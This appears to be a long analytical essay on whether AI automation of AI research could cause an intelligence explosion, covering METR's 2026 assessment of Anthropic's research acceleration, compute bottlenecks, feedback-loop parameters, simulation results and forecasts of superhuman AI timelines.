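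His overall forecast is more cautious. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

Interconnects doubts that companies would let AI researchers use so many chips. Most research computing power goes into fairly predictable improvements to the next model, and companies are unlikely to hand over billions of dollars' worth of it for open-ended exploration. The article also argues that many useful discoveries come from intuition, luck and close study of the data, which would be hard to automate. The commenter replies that a system which can do all AI research can by definition do that work too. This answers the second objection but not the first. But a company might become more willing to share its chips once AI researchers had a record of using them better than people do.

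### Improvements that only show at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that much algorithmic progress helps mainly in large models, which makes Davidson's small experiments less reliable. They could even lead researchers to choose the wrong method. If one method saves 60% of the computing power in a model of any size, and another saves 50% in a small model and 90% in a large one, the first would do better in a small test. But the second would train the large model with a quarter as much computing power as the first. Tests at several sizes might reveal the trend, but they need more chips, and a trend across small models doesn't always continue in large ones.

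A million AI researchers would have few large tests to share. A company whose chips could complete four of its largest training runs in a year, if they did nothing else, could instead run 400 tests at a hundredth of that size, or one a year for every 2,500 researchers. At a ten-thousandth of the size, it could run 40,000 tests, or one for every 25 researchers. Both figures assume that none of the chips are used to run the researchers themselves.

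A fixed stock of chips would also end a kind of progress that needs no new ideas. Some methods work best at large scale, so they save more compute each time a company trains a larger model. Without new chips, an AI workforce would have to replace those gains with its own discoveries.

The limit wouldn't apply immediately, because companies don't normally use all their chips for one model. According to Interconnects, Meta had about 400,000 chips but used only 16,000 to train Llama 3. A company willing to interrupt its other work could train a much larger model without buying more chips, but it could make that jump only once.

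Researchers can test other improvements at full scale with little computation. For example, they can check whether a new way of running a model gives the same answers with less computation by trying it on the existing model, without training another. A million AI researchers could make many such improvements, and each would let the same chips run more copies. A better way to train the next model is harder to test, so a shortage of chips could hold back gains in intelligence even while the workforce was growing quickly. Ho and Whitfill's proposed tests of whether small discoveries work at large scale would help show how serious that shortage would be.

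## What AI help has done to the pace of AI research so far

Experiments with teams of agents give only indirect evidence of how an AI workforce would perform inside a leading company. The companies have more direct evidence, such as test scores for models they haven't released and records of how their staff use AI. Some of this evidence became public in 2026.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied Anthropic from the inside to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal figures on test scores, training computation, staffing and past efficiency gains. METR published its conclusions in November.

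METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's scores on AECI, its own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

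METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration today, although other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace rose to 1.9 times its old level, it would be at about 1.2 times without AI's contribution. METR also found no sign that a shortage of ideas, chips or data would stop further progress within twelve months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

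Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

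Accepting the 80% figure therefore depends largely on trusting METR. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for the work. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

METR hadn't expected to find so much acceleration, because it thought diminishing returns and the need for computing power would make a large speed-up hard to achieve. thezvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Most of METR's team changed their minds, which is some evidence that the redacted material was persuasive, though they still disagreed about parts of it.

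### How the choice of models changes the estimate

The 1.9 is the slope of a line fitted to Anthropic's scores since October 2025, divided by the slope of a line fitted to its earlier scores. The recent slope is about 29 AECI points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15. A few models near the end of the series can change the ratio a lot.

Three of those models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, are unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training finished between July and October. Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7 didn't include the newest models, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure is higher because it does.

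Judging by the public models alone, Anthropic may instead have made one large jump with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 and otherwise continued at its old pace. A single expensive decision, such as training a much larger model, could produce such a jump. Before METR's study, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large. A feedback loop should instead keep progress faster after the jump than it was before.

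The unreleased models make a jump alone hard to believe, but a jump combined with a steeper slope remains possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that a slope 1.63 times the old one then fitted the data quite well. The exercise is informal and relies on a handful of points with wide error bars, but it suggests that part of the 1.9 could come from a single step that Anthropic can't easily repeat.

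Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this result may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The index is also hard to interpret. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes, describes Anthropic's version (AECI) as covering about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Few tests connect it to Epoch's public index, so a point on one isn't directly comparable with a point on the other. Both indexes also favour tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR thinks this could exaggerate progress on messier work, but also notes that AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world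 effects.

### The public record

In April 2026, Epoch AI checked public data for an acceleration in AI capabilities. It took four measures and fitted several curves to each, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which gets steeper and steeper. It then compared how well the curves predicted results they had not been fitted to. This guards against choosing a more complicated curve merely because it can bend to match past data.

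Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster around April 2024, according to Epoch AI, and METR's time horizon began to grow about 40% faster that October. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering.

That acceleration came too early for AI help to have caused much of it. Cunningham and colleagues found no clear effect of AI on engineers' productivity as late as February 2025. People can therefore nearly double the pace of progress by finding a better training method, without any feedback loop. A similar discovery could have contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, which METR thinks had important causes other than AI.

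Since then the best public ECI score has risen at a nearly steady rate. It rose 17 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the longer trend. The rise should have been much larger if the whole industry had doubled its pace in October 2025.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the leaders for a while without moving the frontier, which may be one reason Anthropic accelerated while the public frontier didn't.

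Catching up with rivals probably explains only part of the gain. At twice its old pace, Anthropic made an extra year's worth of progress in one year. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A change in Anthropic's position would explain the whole extra year only if the company had gone from a few months behind its rivals to several months ahead. Anthropic's old pace may also have been unusually slow, which METR lists as a reason its estimate could be too high.

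Progress could have accelerated recently in private even though the public trend is steady. Anthropic's most capable models in October were unreleased, so they could not affect Epoch's index. If their scores hold up, the public trend should steepen after companies release similarly capable models.

### How much more research a doubled pace requires

If AI doubled the overall pace, it must have increased the amount of research by much more than two times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, explains why in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Her calculation has four steps:

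1. If training computation keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses 2 to 3 times.
2. Finding better software takes experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to increase by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the amount of help must keep growing just to maintain the new pace.
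4. After several months at that pace, researchers may need about ten times as much effective labour as they would have without AI.

She uses "tenfold labour" to mean that everyone works as if they had ten days for each calendar day, not that they have ten times as many colleagues.

Her second step assumes that extra labour can make up for scarce experiments fairly well, with ρ at 0 in the formula that Davidson used. At a ρ of −0.4, the value from American manufacturing, tripling the pace of software progress would take about 22 times the labour. At −1 it would be impossible, because extra labour could at most double the pace. If METR is right about both the size of the acceleration and its cause, the most severe versions of the compute bottleneck don't fit Anthropic's recent experience. The evidence is weaker against milder versions, particularly because better software may also have reduced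 the compute each experiment needs.

Anthropic's staff report productivity gains of the size Cotra's calculation requires. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and faster individuals don't necessarily make the company faster by the same amount.

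There are good reasons for that doubt. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain. Taken literally, the claim means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff could do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a risk report, partly because of the survey's small sample and the way its questions were framed.

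In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

### Other things that changed

Anthropic also hired people and spent more on research in the same year. Of the eleven researchers dprkay counts as quoted in METR's report, two named hiring as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest. Another favoured a cause unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

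As Rodriguez explains it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's answer is that hiring, new data or a breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. This is plausible for a single breakthrough, whose effect should fade as researchers use up the ideas that follow from it. It is less convincing for staff or data if the company kept adding them at an increasing rate. The evidence that would settle this was presumably redacted.

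Naam reports that Imas and Garicano, the economists who found that each unit of AI progress was costing more, also found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of this acceleration. They left open how much came from AI. Their finding need not contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training computation. Some of the extra spending may also have paid for the AI help, since running AI for the company's own researchers costs money.

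OpenAI reports that its use of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, rose 124-fold per researcher, while the number of experiments rose only 1.6-fold. If the extra tokens alone caused that increase, the number of experiments would be growing as token use to the power of about 0.1, near the bottom of Naam's ladder of returns.

That comparison probably understates how much AI has helped. The number of experiments depends heavily on the supply of chips, and many of the tokens went on writing code, analysing results or planning. Experiments designed with AI help may also be more informative than older ones. But the figures show that a huge increase in AI labour has not brought anything like a proportional increase in the number of ideas a company can test.

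### Assistants more than replacements

AI could double the pace of research without being able to do much of it alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the acceleration comes from AI assisting people. The models can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

OpenAI's records of its own research show how limited this independence is. Naam used them to calculate a time horizon like METR's, but for an 80% success rate. He got about 16 minutes, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. A similar chart from Google gives about nine minutes. OpenAI also reported in September that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

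When Naam converted ECI benchmark scores into METR time horizons, he got task lengths 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the difference arises because METR times people with general programming skill, while an expert who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark estimates are still three to four times as long, probably because real research is messy. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted.

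A short horizon still allows a large speed-up if people can check the work quickly. Suppose a researcher has ten tasks that would each take 16 minutes by hand, or 160 minutes in total. An AI does eight of them correctly. The researcher spends two minutes checking each of the ten, then 32 minutes redoing the two that the AI got wrong. That takes 52 minutes of the researcher's time, about a third of the original total. The saving disappears if checking takes nearly as long as doing the task, as it may for a new idea about how to train a model.

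Anthropic measures independence differently, by estimating the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact figure may be inaccurate, but measurement error alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

The work that Claude leads can't by itself explain a doubled pace. If 26% of the work took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. People must also have become much faster at the work they still lead, which agrees with what METR heard in its interviews.

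Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI could take over a whole research project in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly.

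Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic's unreleased models are more capable than the ones in the study. The original authors may also have been harsh judges, since they had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, the result fits the companies' evidence that AI has become good at building and running experiments sooner than at producing research that experts accept.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) looked at public models later in November and concluded that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic has the same problem with its benchmarks, because its best models now get close to full marks on many of them.

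### From a faster pace to a value of r

If METR is right, then for about a year AI help has more than made up for the growing difficulty of research at Anthropic. That is evidence that difficulty doesn't always have to rise as fast as research effort, but it doesn't establish that r is above 1.

A rough calculation suggests that research output has risen much less than staff productivity. If we take the staff's twelvefold gain in productivity at face value and assume, as Cotra does, that labour and experiments matter equally, total research output is about 3.5 times (the square root of 12) what it would have been.

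With r at 1, efficiency triples when cumulative research triples. A normal year therefore adds two units of research to every unit already done. A year with 3.5 times as much research adds seven, so the total reaches eight and efficiency rises eightfold. That makes software progress about 1.9 times as fast and overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. The same calculation for other values of r gives these results:

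| r | Gain in software efficiency over the year | Overall pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.4-fold | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 8-fold | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 13-fold | 1.7 times |
| 5 | 22-fold | 1.9 times |

METR considers every value in the last column plausible. Its central estimate alone would suggest an r well above 1, while its figure for all developers together is consistent with an r of 1. The amount of AI help is as uncertain as the pace. If research output had risen 13-fold instead of 3.5-fold, an r of 1 would be enough to double the overall pace.

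The threshold at 1 also applies to the case where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, but Anthropic still had human researchers and a growing supply of computing power. Some of the acceleration may also come from AI taking over more of the work. This can speed up research even if r is below 1, but it can't continue after AI does everything. It is therefore hard to use a single year of faster progress to test Naam's estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

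A second doubling would be more informative, especially if chip supply, staff numbers and spending on AI agents grew no faster than before. A slowdown would be harder to interpret. On 30 November 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker also reports that the company now waits 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. If Anthropic's scores rise more slowly in 2027, these decisions could be the reason, even if better models are no harder to build.

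## How the difficulty of intelligence changes the timetable

We can tell from r whether progress would speed up or slow down, but not how long it would take. With the same r, a thousandfold gain in software efficiency could take a few months or several years. To get a date, we also need to know how long the first doubling takes and when AI starts doing most of the research.

### Ten doublings

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency in the research equation takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table below shows how long ten doublings, a 1,024-fold gain, would take if the first took six months, which is roughly the recent pace. The values of λ and β are made up for illustration, so none of the rows is a forecast.

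| λ | β | r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 days | 20 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 months | 45 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 15 months | 100 months |

The thousandfold gain still takes almost four years when r is 1.2 and progress accelerates, and only a little over eight when r is 0.8 and progress keeps slowing. The difference is even smaller at first. After two years, efficiency has doubled about 4.5 times if r is 1.2, 4 times if r is 1 and 3.5 times if r is 0.8. People could easily miss a difference of that size with current measurements, so they might not know until years later whether r was above or below 1.

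*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) gives an estimate very close to the threshold. It separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work AI gets done on each chip. If AI only gets more work done per chip, people become the bottleneck on the tasks it can't do. If it only becomes able to do more tasks, the same chips have to cover more of them. An explosion therefore needs both to improve fast enough, and in the long run its speed depends on whichever improves more slowly.

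Tadepalli's central estimates of r are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. With r at 1.07, doubling all the research ever done would make efficiency grow only about 5% faster. But the plausible range of r for efficiency is 0.45 to 2.52, and an explosion happens in 49% of the simulations. That percentage may be too high, because the model leaves out the chips needed for experiments.

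### The first jump

The table assumes that the first doubling still takes six months after AI takes over. That doubling would probably be much quicker, because the AI workforce would be far larger and faster than the human one. A one-off jump in speed divides every time in the last column by the size of the jump, so an eightfold jump would shorten the four times to 2.5, 5.6, 7.5 and 12.5 months. A company with an r of 0.8 and an eightfold jump would therefore reach a thousandfold gain sooner than a company with an r of 2 and no jump.

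Davidson and Tom Houlden use a middle estimate of eight for the speed-up in software progress in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine replacing every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. Answers from five researchers they cite imply that software would then improve about 10 times as fast. When the researchers estimated the separate sources of the gain, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the figure rose to 28. A simple economic calculation gave 15.

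Davidson and Houlden chose a lower range, 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, part of the jump may already have happened.

They then ran many simulations with different values for the jump, for r, for the losses from working in parallel and for how far software can improve, keeping the stock of chips fixed. They put the chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year at about 60%, and of at least ten years' progress at about 20%. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT.

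The 60% depends mostly on the size of the initial jump in the pace of software progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power, so with fixed chips, three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. If the pace stayed constant after the jump, a sixfold jump would be just enough to achieve that in one year, and their range gives a 60% chance of a jump at least that large. Adding the feedback loop hardly changes the figure, because the simulations in which progress slows down offset those in which it speeds up. If every value in the range were halved, the chance of a sixfold jump would fall to about 35%.

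The feedback loop matters more for extreme results. The simulations give a 12% chance of ten years' progress within four months. For that to happen, software would have to improve 60 times as fast as before, on average. That is almost twice the largest jump that Davidson and Houlden allow, so the rest would have to come from further acceleration.

### How far software can improve

Davidson and Houlden assume that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient after AI takes over the research, or 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. As software approaches this ceiling, r falls steadily to zero. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, r reaches 1 after software improves by a bit less than two orders of magnitude. Progress then slows, although most of the possible improvement remains.

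They get the ceiling by comparing AI with the human brain:

1. They suppose that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10^28 calculations, while a person's brain does about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore save about four orders of magnitude. They use a range of two to six.
2. They add four to ten orders of magnitude for learning more efficiently than people do. An AI could study only relevant material, for example, and learn from better explanations.

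The second step involves a lot of guesswork. Part of it takes a rule for how much data a language model of a given size should learn from and applies it to the brain. By that standard, people's lives are far too short to make full use of their brains. Correcting this could save a factor of 10 to 100,000, but nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains. The whole range also goes far beyond experience. The largest measured gain that Davidson and Houlden mention is about a hundredfold over three years, for training a model as good as GPT-2.

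The ceiling hardly affects the chance of making three years' progress in one year, because that needs only about three orders of magnitude. Making ten years' progress in one year needs about ten, so a ceiling in the lower part of the range would rule it out.

### Fast growth without a vertical asymptote

In the first row of the table, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 20.5 months, so efficiency would rise towards infinity as the end of that period approached. The twentieth doubling would take about six hours and the thirtieth about 11 minutes, which is far too little time to train a new model.

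Ord examines what it would take to avoid this problem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Each trip round the loop, from one AI system to the better one it helps to build, takes a certain generation time. He proves that growth in steps has a vertical asymptote only if both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
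- The gains from all those generations add up to infinity.

Chalmers's example, in which each machine takes half as long as the last to build its successor, meets both conditions. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a similar loop in 1985, in which AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. But generation times of 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5) don't shrink fast enough. If the pattern continues forever, the times add up to infinity, so there is no asymptote however large the gains are.

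Growth can still be very fast. Suppose each generation takes three months and adds the square of the current level to that level. Starting from 1, the level rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after 15 months. This is much faster than exponential growth, but the level is finite on every date. If the same rule applied continuously instead of in steps, the level would reach infinity after three months, by which time the stepwise version has only doubled.

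Generation times almost certainly can't get arbitrarily close to zero, because training and testing a new system take time. Ord therefore thinks that growth faster than exponential but without an asymptote is the more likely kind of explosion. He describes a plausible course in which growth speeds up while AI shortens generation times, settles at a very high exponential rate once they can't get any shorter, and then levels off.

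The timetable then depends heavily on the shortest practical generation time. If each generation is four times as efficient as the last, a thousandfold gain takes five generations. That is 15 months if the shortest practical generation is three months, but only five weeks if it is one week. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for further research, which would by itself stretch five generations to at least ten weeks.

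To test whether training time would change their results, Davidson and Houlden ran a variant of their simulations in which developers used some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. The chances of making three or ten years' progress in one year barely changed. But the variant lets training keep getting shorter as progress speeds up, so it doesn't test the effect of a hard minimum on training time.

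### When software alone is not enough

Even if the software loop is too weak for an explosion, AI could still improve chip design and help make more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives rough guesses for each loop.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
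| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude |

Combining the loops raises the chance of acceleration to about 75% for software and chip technology together, and to about 90% for all three. None of these figures takes regulation or war into account.

The software and chip feedback loops can sustain an acceleration together even if neither could alone. Suppose doubling all past software research doubles software efficiency 0.7 times, and doubling all past chip research doubles the chips' computing power 0.5 times. The number of AI researchers depends on both, so it doubles 1.2 times, which is more than the one doubling needed to sustain an acceleration. The 0.5 assumed for chips is only a tenth of the historical figure of about 5. The figure for an AI workforce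 should be lower than 5, because AI would increase research labour but wouldn't immediately add the factories and equipment that chip research also uses.

A weak software loop might therefore only postpone an explosion. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly and then slows down, and chips and factories later bring a second acceleration. In another, there is no quick software phase. Progress starts at about the pace of the early 2020s and speeds up as AI and robots build more of the hardware.

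80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that an explosion driven by software would take 3 to 12 months, while one driven by chips and robots would take 5 to 20 years. Its example of the slower kind is Epoch AI's GATE model, which starts when AI can do 10% of economically important tasks. With the default settings, the world economy doubles within five years and is about 30 times its original size after 15. A slower explosion would give people many more chances to respond, but it would also require AI to do a lot of physical work. If robots can't learn to build and run factories, the slower explosion could stall too.

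### A later start or a slower course

Forecasts of when superhuman AI will arrive combine an estimate of when AI will take over AI research with an estimate of how long the remaining progress will take. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

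The group's AI Futures Project update later in 2026 explains one way to reach such a date. Kokotajlo estimates that coding is twice as fast with AI today as without it, and would be about 20 times as fast with an automated coder. He thinks the gain, meaning the speedup minus 1, doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which would be the spring of 2028 if counted from the middle of 2026. The forecast is sensitive to the doubling time, which comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. Another member of the group gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

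The next stage ends with an AI that beats top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses an AI Futures figure of 18 months for this stage if a company goes at full speed. If the stage began in mid-2028, such a system would arrive around the end of 2029. AI Futures has since added training runs to its model, which makes the stage somewhat slower. But the model leaves out AI's work on better hardware, so Eli Lifland shortens the model's estimate.

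80,000 Hours expects a later start. In the scenario it finds quite likely, progress gradually slows after 2028 because computing power becomes harder to scale up. AI remains very useful but can't plan over long periods or keep learning on the job. Somebody solves these last problems in the 2030s, and a fast software explosion follows. 80,000 Hours and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about when the explosion starts, because both expect progress to be quick once AI can do the research.

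A forecaster can also expect an earlier start and slower progress afterwards. One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expects an automated coder sooner than Lifland does, but AI that outperforms the top experts later.

Two forecasts can give the same date for AI surpassing the best experts but differ on when it takes over research and how long it then needs. If AI takes over research in mid-2028 and needs six years, it surpasses the best experts in mid-2034. If it takes over in mid-2033 and needs only one year, the date is the same. People would have six years to see what automated research was doing in the first case, but only one in the second.

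If better AI is hard to build, the first automated researcher takes longer to make, and each later gain may take longer too. But a late start isn't evidence that later progress will be slow, because companies could own many more chips by then. *Agreements Have a Clock* similarly argues that if the supply of chips keeps growing during a pause, a company reaches each later level of capability with more computing power than it would have had without the pause.

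80,000 Hours estimates that the total computing power of AI chips doubles roughly every year. At that rate, a five-year delay would multiply computing power by 32. With λ at 0.6, the research equation implies that software research would then go eight times as fast from the same starting level of efficiency. The real speedup would probably be smaller, because chip supply may grow more slowly and researchers would use up some of the easy improvements during the delay.

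### If progress stays steady

The economics writer Noah Smith argues on Noahpinion that this debate may not matter much. He expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years at the current steady pace, even without an explosion. In 2023, leading models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Three years later, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and people still don't count that progress as an intelligence explosion.

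Smith is right that steady progress can produce large gains. How long it would take to produce superhuman AI depends on how much more capable AI has to become, which nobody knows. At the recent rate of 15 ECI points a year, AI would take three years to outperform people in most fields if it needed another 45 points, and ten years if it needed 150.

The difficulty of improving AI matters even if there is never an explosion, because the steady pace also depends on a growing supply of computing power. By the earlier rough estimate, each tenfold gain in effective compute adds about 13 points. If the computing power used for training stopped growing and software efficiency kept tripling every year, the score would rise by only about six points a year, and the same 45 points would take more than seven years. Efficiency gains might also slow, because researchers would have fewer new chips for experiments.

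High test scores may also have less effect than Smith expects. In an earlier post on Noahpinion, he wrote that people still lived "basically the same lives" and that employment hadn't changed much, even though he thought an intelligence explosion had already begun.

Smith also doubts that an explosion would be more dangerous than steady progress, or even easy to tell apart from it. But the same total progress leaves far less time to respond if it takes one year instead of ten. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer every dose of a vaccine. Faster progress also makes a small lead more important. If progress is ten times as fast, a company six months behind its rival is behind by what would be five years of progress at today's pace.

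Smith argues that slowing AI down would achieve little if an intelligence explosion is possible. Halving the pace might delay the start of the explosion from 2032 to 2037, and he doubts that safety research could keep up once the explosion began. His example covers only the start, but if the slowdown stayed in force during the explosion, the explosion would also take twice as long.

A minimum time between generations would slow the explosion even if it didn't delay the start. If each generation were four times as efficient as the last, a millionfold gain would take ten generations. With at least three months between generations, that would take at least two and a half years, unless developers found a way to make each generation's gain larger.
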